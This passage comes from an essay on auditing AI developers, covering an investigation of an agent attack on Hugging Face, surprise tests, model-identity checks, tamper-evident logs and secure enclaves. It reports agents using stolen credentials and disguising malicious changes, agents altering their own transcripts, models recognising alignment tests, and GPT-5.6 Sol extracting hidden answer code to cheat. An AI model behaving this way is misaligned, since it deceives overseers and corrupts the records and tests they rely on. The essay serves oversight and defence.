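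A company's records can therefore be wrong even if nobody at the company intends to mislead an auditor. OpenAI attested that it had given the investigators unredacted transcripts, and they saw no sign that this was untrue. But the attestation covered only what staff had done to the transcripts, so a manager could have signed it in good faith and still handed over a file that was wrong about what an agent had done.

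Internal records are usually more trustworthy than a letter to the auditor because their writers were not trying to persuade anyone. An AI agent's log lacks that advantage if the agent acts as though it will be graded on the log. The agent may even alter the log to remove contradictions that would expose it.

An auditor who relies on such logs needs to ask what the agents, as well as the staff, could have changed. One remedy is to keep a copy that neither can alter. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as strongly as other security-critical systems.

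### AI agents as the investigators' assistants

The investigators could not have read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would equal roughly a billion words of ordinary English, which would take one person more than 20 years to read at eight hours a day.

The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans or to warn them, and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but say they often had to defer to the agents. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from some searches, including the final one for attempts to evade security checks.

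Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was "very credulous" AI analysis, which often adopted the reasoning of the agents it was supposed to examine.

In one example from Wijk and colleagues, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it as something harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

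There was also something like a conflict of interest. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using the model to report on other copies of itself. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Using a model from a different developer might have reduced this risk, though that model could have made just as many careless errors.

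Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. The weaknesses matter less for the message counts and for tracing who sent them, because the investigators could do both with fairly mechanical methods. OpenAI repeated one of those checks. The finding that agents very rarely tried to deceive humans is less secure, because it depends on a credulous reader having noticed signs of deception.

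### Redaction summary statements

Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the published report. Their private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 of these publicly, and they paraphrased some of the others. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, and the number of times the agents' environments had reset.

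The Hugging Face report and the *Frontier Risk Report* both begin with a redaction summary statement, in which METR says whether a company removed anything important to METR's conclusions without the text noting it. In the Hugging Face report, METR says that OpenAI did not, "except where explicitly noted". Where possible, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe redactions where they occurred. If they had failed to agree on wording for an important redaction, the opening statement would have had to reflect that.

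The statement gives an assessor some leverage, because a company can still remove an important finding but can't then get a clean statement. The assessor decides which findings are important. METR acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported the main claims of the *Frontier Risk Report*, and that it did not qualify its statement as a result. It also says it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. A clean statement therefore means that METR considered the remaining text a fair basis for its conclusions, but it does not cover evidence that METR never received.

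Besides influencing what was redacted from the Hugging Face report, OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own account of the incident before it and their report came out on 26 August, and they did not check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the investigators' assessment informed the company's analysis, and that OpenAI had also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The investigators' involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

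### Was the investigation independent?

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms. One critic was Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, even though Redwood's chief scientist was one of the investigators. He told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure was probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem.

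Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejected the argument that trade secrets justify denying outsiders access. Outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, she said, even though their makers also care about intellectual property. In November, Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that no investigation of the company could be truly independent if OpenAI had the final say over much of what it covered.

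The investigators had addressed some of this in the report. They described OpenAI as very forthcoming and said it had answered their questions and shared additional data when asked. They wrote that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said this had affected some of their decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Indian Express that the collaboration set an important precedent for the industry.

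The evidence mostly supports the investigators on the data. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and eventually about 1,300, which gave the team what it needed to show that the earlier selection had been inadequate. A company that wanted only a favourable report could have stopped after the first visit.

The critics have the better case on scope, and METR's own earlier proposal supports them. The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a description of what an outside investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The team at OpenAI could do neither. The seven questions also left out three topics METR had proposed, which are the most important ones for judging whether the incident could happen again: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern,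 whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

The worry about future invitations explains why the investigators accepted these terms, but it also supports the critics' complaint, because an assessor that needs the company's permission for its next investigation has a reason to be gentle in this one. If the investigators had refused in August, there would probably have been no outside investigation, and the public would have had only OpenAI's shorter and less detailed account. I think their choice was defensible, though the terms were not good. Under the November agreements, OpenAI will again give METR a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

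## Can an AI developer be tested without warning?

An outsider can test a released AI model without warning the developer by opening a customer account. Almost every other check requires the company to grant access, so it knows about the check in advance. Announced visits to Finnish food plants found fewer problems than unannounced ones. An AI developer with notice can fix problems before the test, and it also chooses which version of the model the testers receive.

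### What the developer knows in advance

When outsiders test a model before release, the developer sets the dates, knows who the testers are and gives them access. It may supply an unfinished version, as OpenAI did when METR tested an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5. Sometimes the developer also supplies the questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 with malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. Even though OpenAI knew the requests, the testers found a single method that got harmful answers across them.

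Testers often have little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack author miclchen used an AI model to help collect published figures on testing time and checked some of them by hand. The table shows some of these figures for 2025 and 2026.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
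| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

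The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. None of the tests in the table lasted that long, but they may not be typical, because many companies publish no figure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that Google gave one tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro three to five weeks and that xAI allowed more than five weeks for Grok 4. These figures are hard to confirm because neither company named its testers.

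Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second version two days later. Apollo gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop. A short window like this gives the tester less time to notice anything odd, but it doesn't surprise the developer, which sets the launch date.

### When the tested product is not the one in use

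Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software relied on signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's finding that these signals closely matched the official test procedure.

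Carmakers had to test vehicles already on the market, and EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory, some of them chosen at random. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, notes that neither programme revealed Volkswagen's defeat devices. Giving less notice of the test date or the choice of car would not have helped, because the software responded to the test procedure.

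The deception was discovered after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. The engineers drove around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco with portable instruments. One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, WVU Today (2015) reported. A BMW met the emissions targets, so the roads and instruments were unlikely to be the cause. Volkswagen at first described the excess as a software problem that a voluntary recall would fix. When EPA later expanded its tests, an official told Good Morning America that the agency would not tell carmakers what the new tests were.

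An AI developer can get a similar result by submitting a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and entered a version of it on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. Meta had customised this version to please human judges. Its answers were longer than usual, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also said that it had published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, would add the publicly available version and had changed its rules. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used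 different models for different benchmarks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the release. A few companies could try several variants this way and withdraw scores they did not like. This would help a company even if it never tuned a model for the test. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so its actual advantage is unknown.

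### Checking that two interfaces serve the same model

If an auditor suspects that the developer gave her a different model from the one customers use, she can compare the two. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so she has to compare the patterns in many answers from each.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes one way to do this. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to both interfaces, about ten times each, and asks for a short continuation of a text. She then counts how often two answers to a prompt have the same piece of text in the same position. If answers from different interfaces match less often than answers from the same interface, the models may differ. To test whether chance could explain the gap, she shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the gap each time. If hardly any shuffle produces a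 gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. Some versions were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. But a provider may alter a model for ordinary reasons, such as storing its weights less precisely to save money.

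Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer, even cheaper test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They repeatedly ask a model to make a simple choice, such as picking a number or a colour. Models tend to pick some options more often than others. If one interface returned the number 7 in 40 of 50 attempts and another returned it in 15 of 50, they would almost certainly not be running the same model with the same settings. Using five such questions and 250 requests, the researchers achieved high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. They estimate that a check costs less than five US cents for the four models they priced.

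The test needs to use the same settings throughout, because changing a model's standing instructions can make the test report a difference even when the model is the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that copies of one model can look quite different, even at a reputable provider, because they run on different software.

A provider can also hide a substitute by using it for only some requests. If the substitute answers one request in ten, the difference between the two patterns shrinks to a tenth, and an auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. Or the provider could recognise when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did, and send only the test questions to the genuine model, a risk Miao and colleagues warn about.

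These researchers mostly tested companies that host or resell another company's model, but an auditor could use the same methods on a developer. After release, she could compare the public model with the version she tested earlier, as Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2. She could also keep checking for later changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of extra training by repeatedly requesting one token and recording its probability. Their method costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones, but it works only if the interface returns those probabilities.

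### Four kinds of surprise

**Customer accounts.** *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unofficial resellers of leading models without contacting them, because a warning might have changed how the services behaved. Of the 24 interfaces checked, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official interface but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that their identity test can support, but not prove, a conclusion about which model a reseller used.

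An auditor that bought access from a developer in the same way could check whether customers get the model it tested and whether the safeguards work as the company says. The auditor would also be freer to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who independently test a released model do not need its approval to publish their results. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

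Terms of service are one obstacle, since they can forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards. An auditor who makes hundreds of requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack also looks like a criminal, and the company may close her account before she finishes if its monitoring works. She could spread the requests over several accounts and mix them with ordinary questions, but criminals do that too. Brundage and colleagues want developers and governments to create safe harbours to protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk, but it would not stop an automatic system from blocking the account. An auditor with a customer account also cannot reach a model that the company uses only internally.

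An auditor can tell the company when she will test the model but not what she will ask. Unseen questions can show whether the model has a general ability or has learned the answers to a familiar test. They can also reveal safeguards that work only against well-known attacks.

An auditor's questions usually have to pass through the developer's computers, so after the first run the company could read them and train its next model on them. Companies that sign the EU code agree not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic uses settings that retain no data from external evaluations, and Google said it neither logs nor keeps the inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. These are mostly the companies' own claims, and an auditor cannot easily confirm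 that nobody kept a copy. Auditors can write new questions for each test, but that takes time and makes it harder to compare models over the years. A secure enclave would stop the developer from watching the test, but it is still unproven for systems in commercial use.

An auditor could request records or interviews at short notice. If the auditor named 20 access records at 10 a.m. and wanted them by noon, staff would have little time to work out which were embarrassing, let alone rewrite them consistently. If the auditor asked to interview the engineer on duty that afternoon, the developer would have little time to coach the engineer. Such requests are well suited to checking what people did, such as whether anyone used a model before its safety review, which no test of the model can settle.

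The auditor needs the company's agreement to make such requests, unless the law gives her a right to the evidence. Even a willing company may be slow, as OpenAI was with the fuller data for the Hugging Face investigation. Records may contain customers' private information, and a company could use the need for legal review as a reason to delay. The auditor and the company could agree in advance which systems she can query directly. She could then choose which records to see and when, without waiting for anyone to collect them. Even then, records she gets quickly may be incomplete.

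Brundage and colleagues propose unannounced site visits only at AAL-4, which is not yet feasible. At a data centre, an inspector could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the company's inventory and look for undeclared machines. At an office, she might meet a team whose work is missing from the documents.

An inspector who arrived at a data centre unannounced would learn little about what the machines were doing. A rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a secret model or answering customers' questions, and staff elsewhere could stop the work while the inspector was still at the gate. Inspectors would therefore also need reliable records of computing power. Visits would be difficult to arrange too, since a developer may use data centres in several countries and rent many of them from other companies.

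### A test can surprise the company but not the model

An auditor who has kept her visit secret from every employee can still get a misleading result if the AI model detects the test and behaves differently. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly, by providing information suggesting that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). None of the comparison samples without the incentive showed such signs.

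A prompt that mentions the consequences of a high score is a strong hint that somebody is testing the model, so the 52 per cent does not measure how often GPT-5.5 recognises tests in general. The result does show that good behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret, because an auditor can't tell whether the model would have behaved as well without the hint.

METR found a related problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasoned a lot about the test environment, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted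 as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. Keeping the answers secret from OpenAI would not have solved this, because the model found information inside the test itself.

METR was somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was obvious and that OpenAI had reported incidents from its own monitoring. METR says it might worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional test before release cannot settle whether this has happened, and that an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

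Auditors can make tests look more like ordinary work and examine the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised them. OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo access to such reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. A mention of a test in the reasoning is useful evidence that the model recognised it, but the lack of a mention is weaker evidence that it didn't. A better check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use. The West Virginia engineers did much the same with cars by testing them on the road, but the developer of an AI model usually holds the records of its use.

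### What developers can reasonably object to

Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. Such theft would be easier if a company had to admit anyone who claimed to be an auditor. Disguised tests through customer accounts may instead lead staff to spend days investigating a harmless auditor.

A company could approve a group of inspectors in advance, as countries do for nuclear inspections, and require them to work on monitored devices. For disguised tests, one or two senior staff could hold a sealed list of the auditor's accounts and open it only if an investigation became serious. An independent body would keep the list more safely than the developer, whose staff might be tempted to look. Companies already do something similar when they hire outsiders to attack their computer systems, often without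 telling most of the security team when the attack will happen.

A surprise request during a launch could take engineers away from urgent work, including work on safety. This is a good reason to limit how many requests an auditor can make, but not to exempt launches, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. The burden varies with the type of test. An identity test adds 250 short requests to a service that handles vast numbers of them, and a request for 20 records might occupy one person for a morning. A site visit by several specialists would be much more disruptive, so a company could reasonably expect it to be rare.

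The developers' best argument against unannounced tests is that the testing may be wasted. OpenAI's guidance to evaluators explains how a tester without the developer's help can underestimate a model, though it is not about surprise tests. Results depend on the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its work) and on how much computing the tester allows. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token limit in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. A tester who arrived unannounced with a poor harness and little computing might wrongly conclude that a dangerous model was safe. Tests can also fail because the task itself is broken, for instance when a necessary file is missing.

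A developer's cooperation can also help a tester interpret an unclear result. METR's own measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol were too uncertain to rely on, so METR used other test scores from OpenAI to help judge whether the model's abilities were far beyond those of competing models.

The developer can give most of this help without knowing the test's date or questions. OpenAI gives outside assessors a guide to setting up its harness, and an auditor could use such a guide at any time. She could also practise on an announced test and later repeat it unannounced with new questions. The objection also applies mainly to tests that find nothing. If an auditor gets a model to produce working attack code even with a basic set-up, the safeguard has failed. If she gets nothing, she has learned little about what a more skilled attacker could do. Unannounced tests are therefore most useful for checking whether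 safeguards work and whether the public model matches the tested one, while measuring the limits of a model's abilities usually requires the developer's help.

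## Who should hold the records, and what would independent custody prove?

An auditor who asks for records at two hours' notice still gets them from the company's own servers. If an outside body already held copies, nobody at the company could edit or delete those copies after the request arrived. How much this would help depends on whether the auditor doubts that events were recorded, that the records are unchanged, or that she has received all of them. Outside custody can show that a record has not changed, and it makes records harder to withhold, but it can't show that every event was recorded.

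### Missing, altered and withheld records

Suppose a developer claims that nobody used a new model before its safety review ended on 3 June, but an engineer queried the model on 2 June. The auditor might find no trace of the query in the log, for one of three reasons.

| What happened to the entry | Would an outside custodian help? |
|---|---|
| It never existed, because the engineer's test server did not log queries | No. The custodian would hold a genuine log without the query |
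| Somebody changed or deleted it later | Yes, if the custodian received its copy before the change |
| It exists, but the company left it out of the files for the auditor | Partly. The auditor could ask the custodian for everything it held, but the company may never have sent it that log |

Financial auditing standards distinguish between checking that recorded events happened and checking that the records include every event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log is signed and protected against later changes, but the agent could still leave an email out of it. The auditor compares the agent's log with the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. A single email sent without approval would disprove the claim. To support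 the claim, the auditor would have to match every email to an approval, but she can't do so for one email because the firm lost an hour of approval records when it moved them to new storage.

If no second record exists, an auditor could test the logging system. With the developer's permission, she could send 100 queries to a model from several teams' machines, note the times and later check the log for each query. If ten were missing, she would know that staff could use the model without being logged, but not whether anyone had done so.

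### Banks, drug trials and nuclear sites

Other kinds of inspection have long relied on evidence that the inspected party does not hold. A client can forge its own bank statements, so financial auditors often ask the bank to confirm the balance. Under auditing standards, the auditor chooses whom to ask, sends the request herself and receives the reply directly. The reply is strong evidence about that account, but it may not reveal an account at another bank.

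An outside custodian is little help if the auditor can reach it only through the company or an intermediary the company controls. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Trustees were supposed to be holding the money in Asian bank accounts. The Financial Times reported that for three years the company's auditor, EY, had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly about the balances. Two Philippine banks later said that Wirecard was not their client and that documents in their names were false.

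The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires many investment advisers to keep clients' money and securities with a qualified custodian, such as a bank or a broker. Many must also let an independent accountant make an unannounced check of the assets once a year. The SEC tightened these rules in 2009 after the fraud of Bernard Madoff, whose own firm produced its clients' account statements. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency's staff had never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party. The rules still let an adviser's sister company act as custodian, but with extra checks on its controls.

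Drug trials divide custody among several parties. In many large trials, a committee of outside experts monitors the results for each treatment during the trial. The company paying for the trial normally can't see those results, so it can't stop the trial early at a point when the drug looks good. Hospitals keep the patients' original records, and under international guidelines the company should not have exclusive control of the data the hospitals report.

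Independent custody lets someone outside the company detect selective publication, although it does not prevent it. A paper in 2000 on the painkiller Celebrex reported only the first six months of two trials that had lasted longer. Its readers had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, but the US drug regulator could compare the paper with the full results, in which much of the drug's apparent advantage for the stomach disappeared.

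The International Atomic Energy Agency uses its own seals and cameras inside nuclear facilities that it does not run. Inspectors check a container's contents before sealing it, and if the seal is intact when they return, they can usually rely on the earlier check. If they sealed the container without checking it, the seal would protect whatever the operator had put inside. Similarly, if nobody checked an AI company's log before an independent custodian took it, custody would preserve any false or missing entries.

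The agency also needs to get its recordings back. From February 2021, Iran let some of the agency's cameras keep running but kept the recordings. In June 2022, Iran had many of the cameras removed. The agency later concluded that it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not reconstruct what it had missed.

### A log with three entries

A company can keep its own log and still let outsiders detect later changes if it uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. In a hash chain, each fingerprint is calculated from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

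An invented log shows how this works with simple arithmetic. Each entry is a number made up of the day in June followed by a two-digit code for the event: 01 for saving a model, 02 for a staff query, 03 for the end of the safety review and 04 for an automated test. Each entry's fingerprint comes from adding the entry to the previous fingerprint, multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits.

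The chain starts from zero. For the first entry, 101 × 37 = 3,737, so the fingerprint is 737. For the second, 737 + 202 = 939 and 939 × 37 = 34,743, so the fingerprint is 743.

| Original entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after somebody changes 202 to 204 and recalculates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, model saved (101) | 737 | 737 |
| 2 June, engineer queries model (202) | 743 | 817 |
| 3 June, safety review ends (303) | 702 | 440 |

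A manager who wanted to hide the query could change 202 to 204 to make it look like an automated test. If he left the fingerprints alone, anyone who repeated the calculation for that entry would get 817 instead of 743. But if he controlled the whole log, he could recalculate that fingerprint and all the later ones, and the altered log would be consistent. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging tool for AI-assisted work, acknowledges this weakness and says the defence is to store the latest fingerprint (hash) externally.

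If the company had sent 702 to an outside body on 3 June, a log ending in 440 would not match that copy. The copy would also expose a deletion, because removing the middle entry makes the log end in 480. It would help detect withheld records too, since an auditor who received only the first and third entries could not reproduce 702 from them.

However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unlogged action leaves no gap in the chain. If nobody had logged the query, the company would have sent 480 on 3 June, and the log would have matched that number from then on.

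The example has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could keep trying small changes until one gave 702. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

The protection starts only when the hash leaves the company. If the company sends one every hour, somebody could still alter an entry made at 9.05 until the 10 o'clock hash goes out. An entry may also be false before it enters the chain. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered their own transcripts, and a chain would preserve the altered version if it received the transcript after the change.

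Companies can send hashes to several kinds of recipient. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording them on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and mentions timestamping services and public transparency logs as alternatives. Using more than one recipient makes it harder for a company to show different versions of a log to different audiences.

### What a genuine record covers

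*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence about AI agents by who could have altered it unnoticed.

| Grade | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Logs that the agent can't alter but its provider can |
| 2 | Logs whose hashes an outside witness holds |
| 3 | Records made inside hardware that can prove which software was running |

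This scale is separate from how much the auditor can see. An auditor with white-box access to every part of a model might still be reading grade 1 files, which the company could have altered.

Even the highest-grade evidence can mislead if the reader assumes it covers more than it does. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and stored a hash of what it found at each. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so the hash may have covered only the beginning of the page. The hash would still have been correct for the bytes it covered, and signing or witnessing it would not have revealed the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include a note of whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out.

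### Tests that neither side can watch

The highest-grade evidence comes mainly from secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip. They hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer.

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts software that both sides have agreed on.
2. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of that software and signs the results with a secret key that dates from its manufacture. This signed statement is a hardware attestation.
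3. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the agreed software.
4. The developer uploads its model and the auditor uploads her questions, both encrypted. Each side reviews and approves the code that will run.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The chip encrypts everything in its memory during the test, so even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break this protection. That assumes the hardware has no flaws, but researchers have found ways to attack several generations of enclaves.

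The code can be a harder problem than the data. A developer may not want to reveal the code that runs its model, but the auditor needs to know that it will not send her questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer hide the sensitive parts and that software check them against a list of permitted operations, none of which can use the network. The auditor would then know that the hidden parts could do arithmetic on her questions but not send them anywhere.

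OpenMined first tried its enclave software, PySyft, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, instead of one of its own, and that five rows from a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential questions. The exercise took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. The computation took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing and approving what to run. It was a useful rehearsal, but neither organisation had to trust the enclave with a real secret.

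*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a commercial Google Gemini model by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. Both used confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers.

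The test was less secure than the design allows. Trask and colleagues report that replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. A tester who already trusted Google would have been well protected against accidental leaks, but one who suspected Google of cheating would have wanted someone else to verify the attestation. The model was one of Google's smaller ones, and Trask and colleagues say the largest models will need clusters of enclaves, which they have not yet tried.

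### Linking the result to the model in use

An enclave can prove that a particular model gave a particular result, but customers may be using a different model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this by having the enclave publish the hashes of the model and the test together with the score. Customers then send their questions to a second enclave, which runs only a model with the same hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

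If companies offered this service, customers would not need the statistical identity tests that auditors now use to compare two interfaces. A developer could still run other models outside the system, including internal ones that no customer uses.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's cloud. They compressed the model to fit and ran it on ordinary processors, because the enclave technology they chose did not support graphics chips (GPUs), which run AI models much faster. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a GPU without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's introduction instead gives 21.7, which is the ratio for ordinary processors without the enclave.

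Most of this penalty comes from the type of processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version on suitable GPUs to cost about five times as much as normal use, while Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5 per cent extra computing for its enclaves. So the technique is probably affordable for a test of a few thousand questions, but nobody has shown what it would cost to serve a leading model to millions of customers this way.

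Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the hardware. Running the same audit on several makers' chips would let each reader choose which attestation to believe. But it would also put the model and the questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the chips could leak them.

### Accounting for computing power

Compute accounting is a way to check for missing records. An auditor estimates how much work a company's chips did, subtracts the declared work she has verified, and examines what is left. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could use this method to prove that it has not done something, such as train a model above a certain size.

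Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and the auditor examines 30 days of their use, or 300,000 chip-days. She verifies declared work and idle time totalling 285,000 chip-days. The unverified 15,000 chip-days, 5 per cent of the total, equal 500 chips running for all 30 days. She can rule out a secret training run that needed 50,000 chip-days, but not one that needed 10,000.

The method is almost useless for checking the claim about early use. An engineer who tried a model for an afternoon might use one chip-day, or 0.0003 per cent of the total. The auditor also has to know about all the company's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) limits the conclusion to the computing clusters included in the accounting.

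Declared work can be hard to measure even when the company is honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A training run that would need 10^25 operations without repetition might take 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest company could claim to have repeated more work than it did and use the leftover computing for something else. One remedy is to rerun parts of the declared work and measure how much computing they take.

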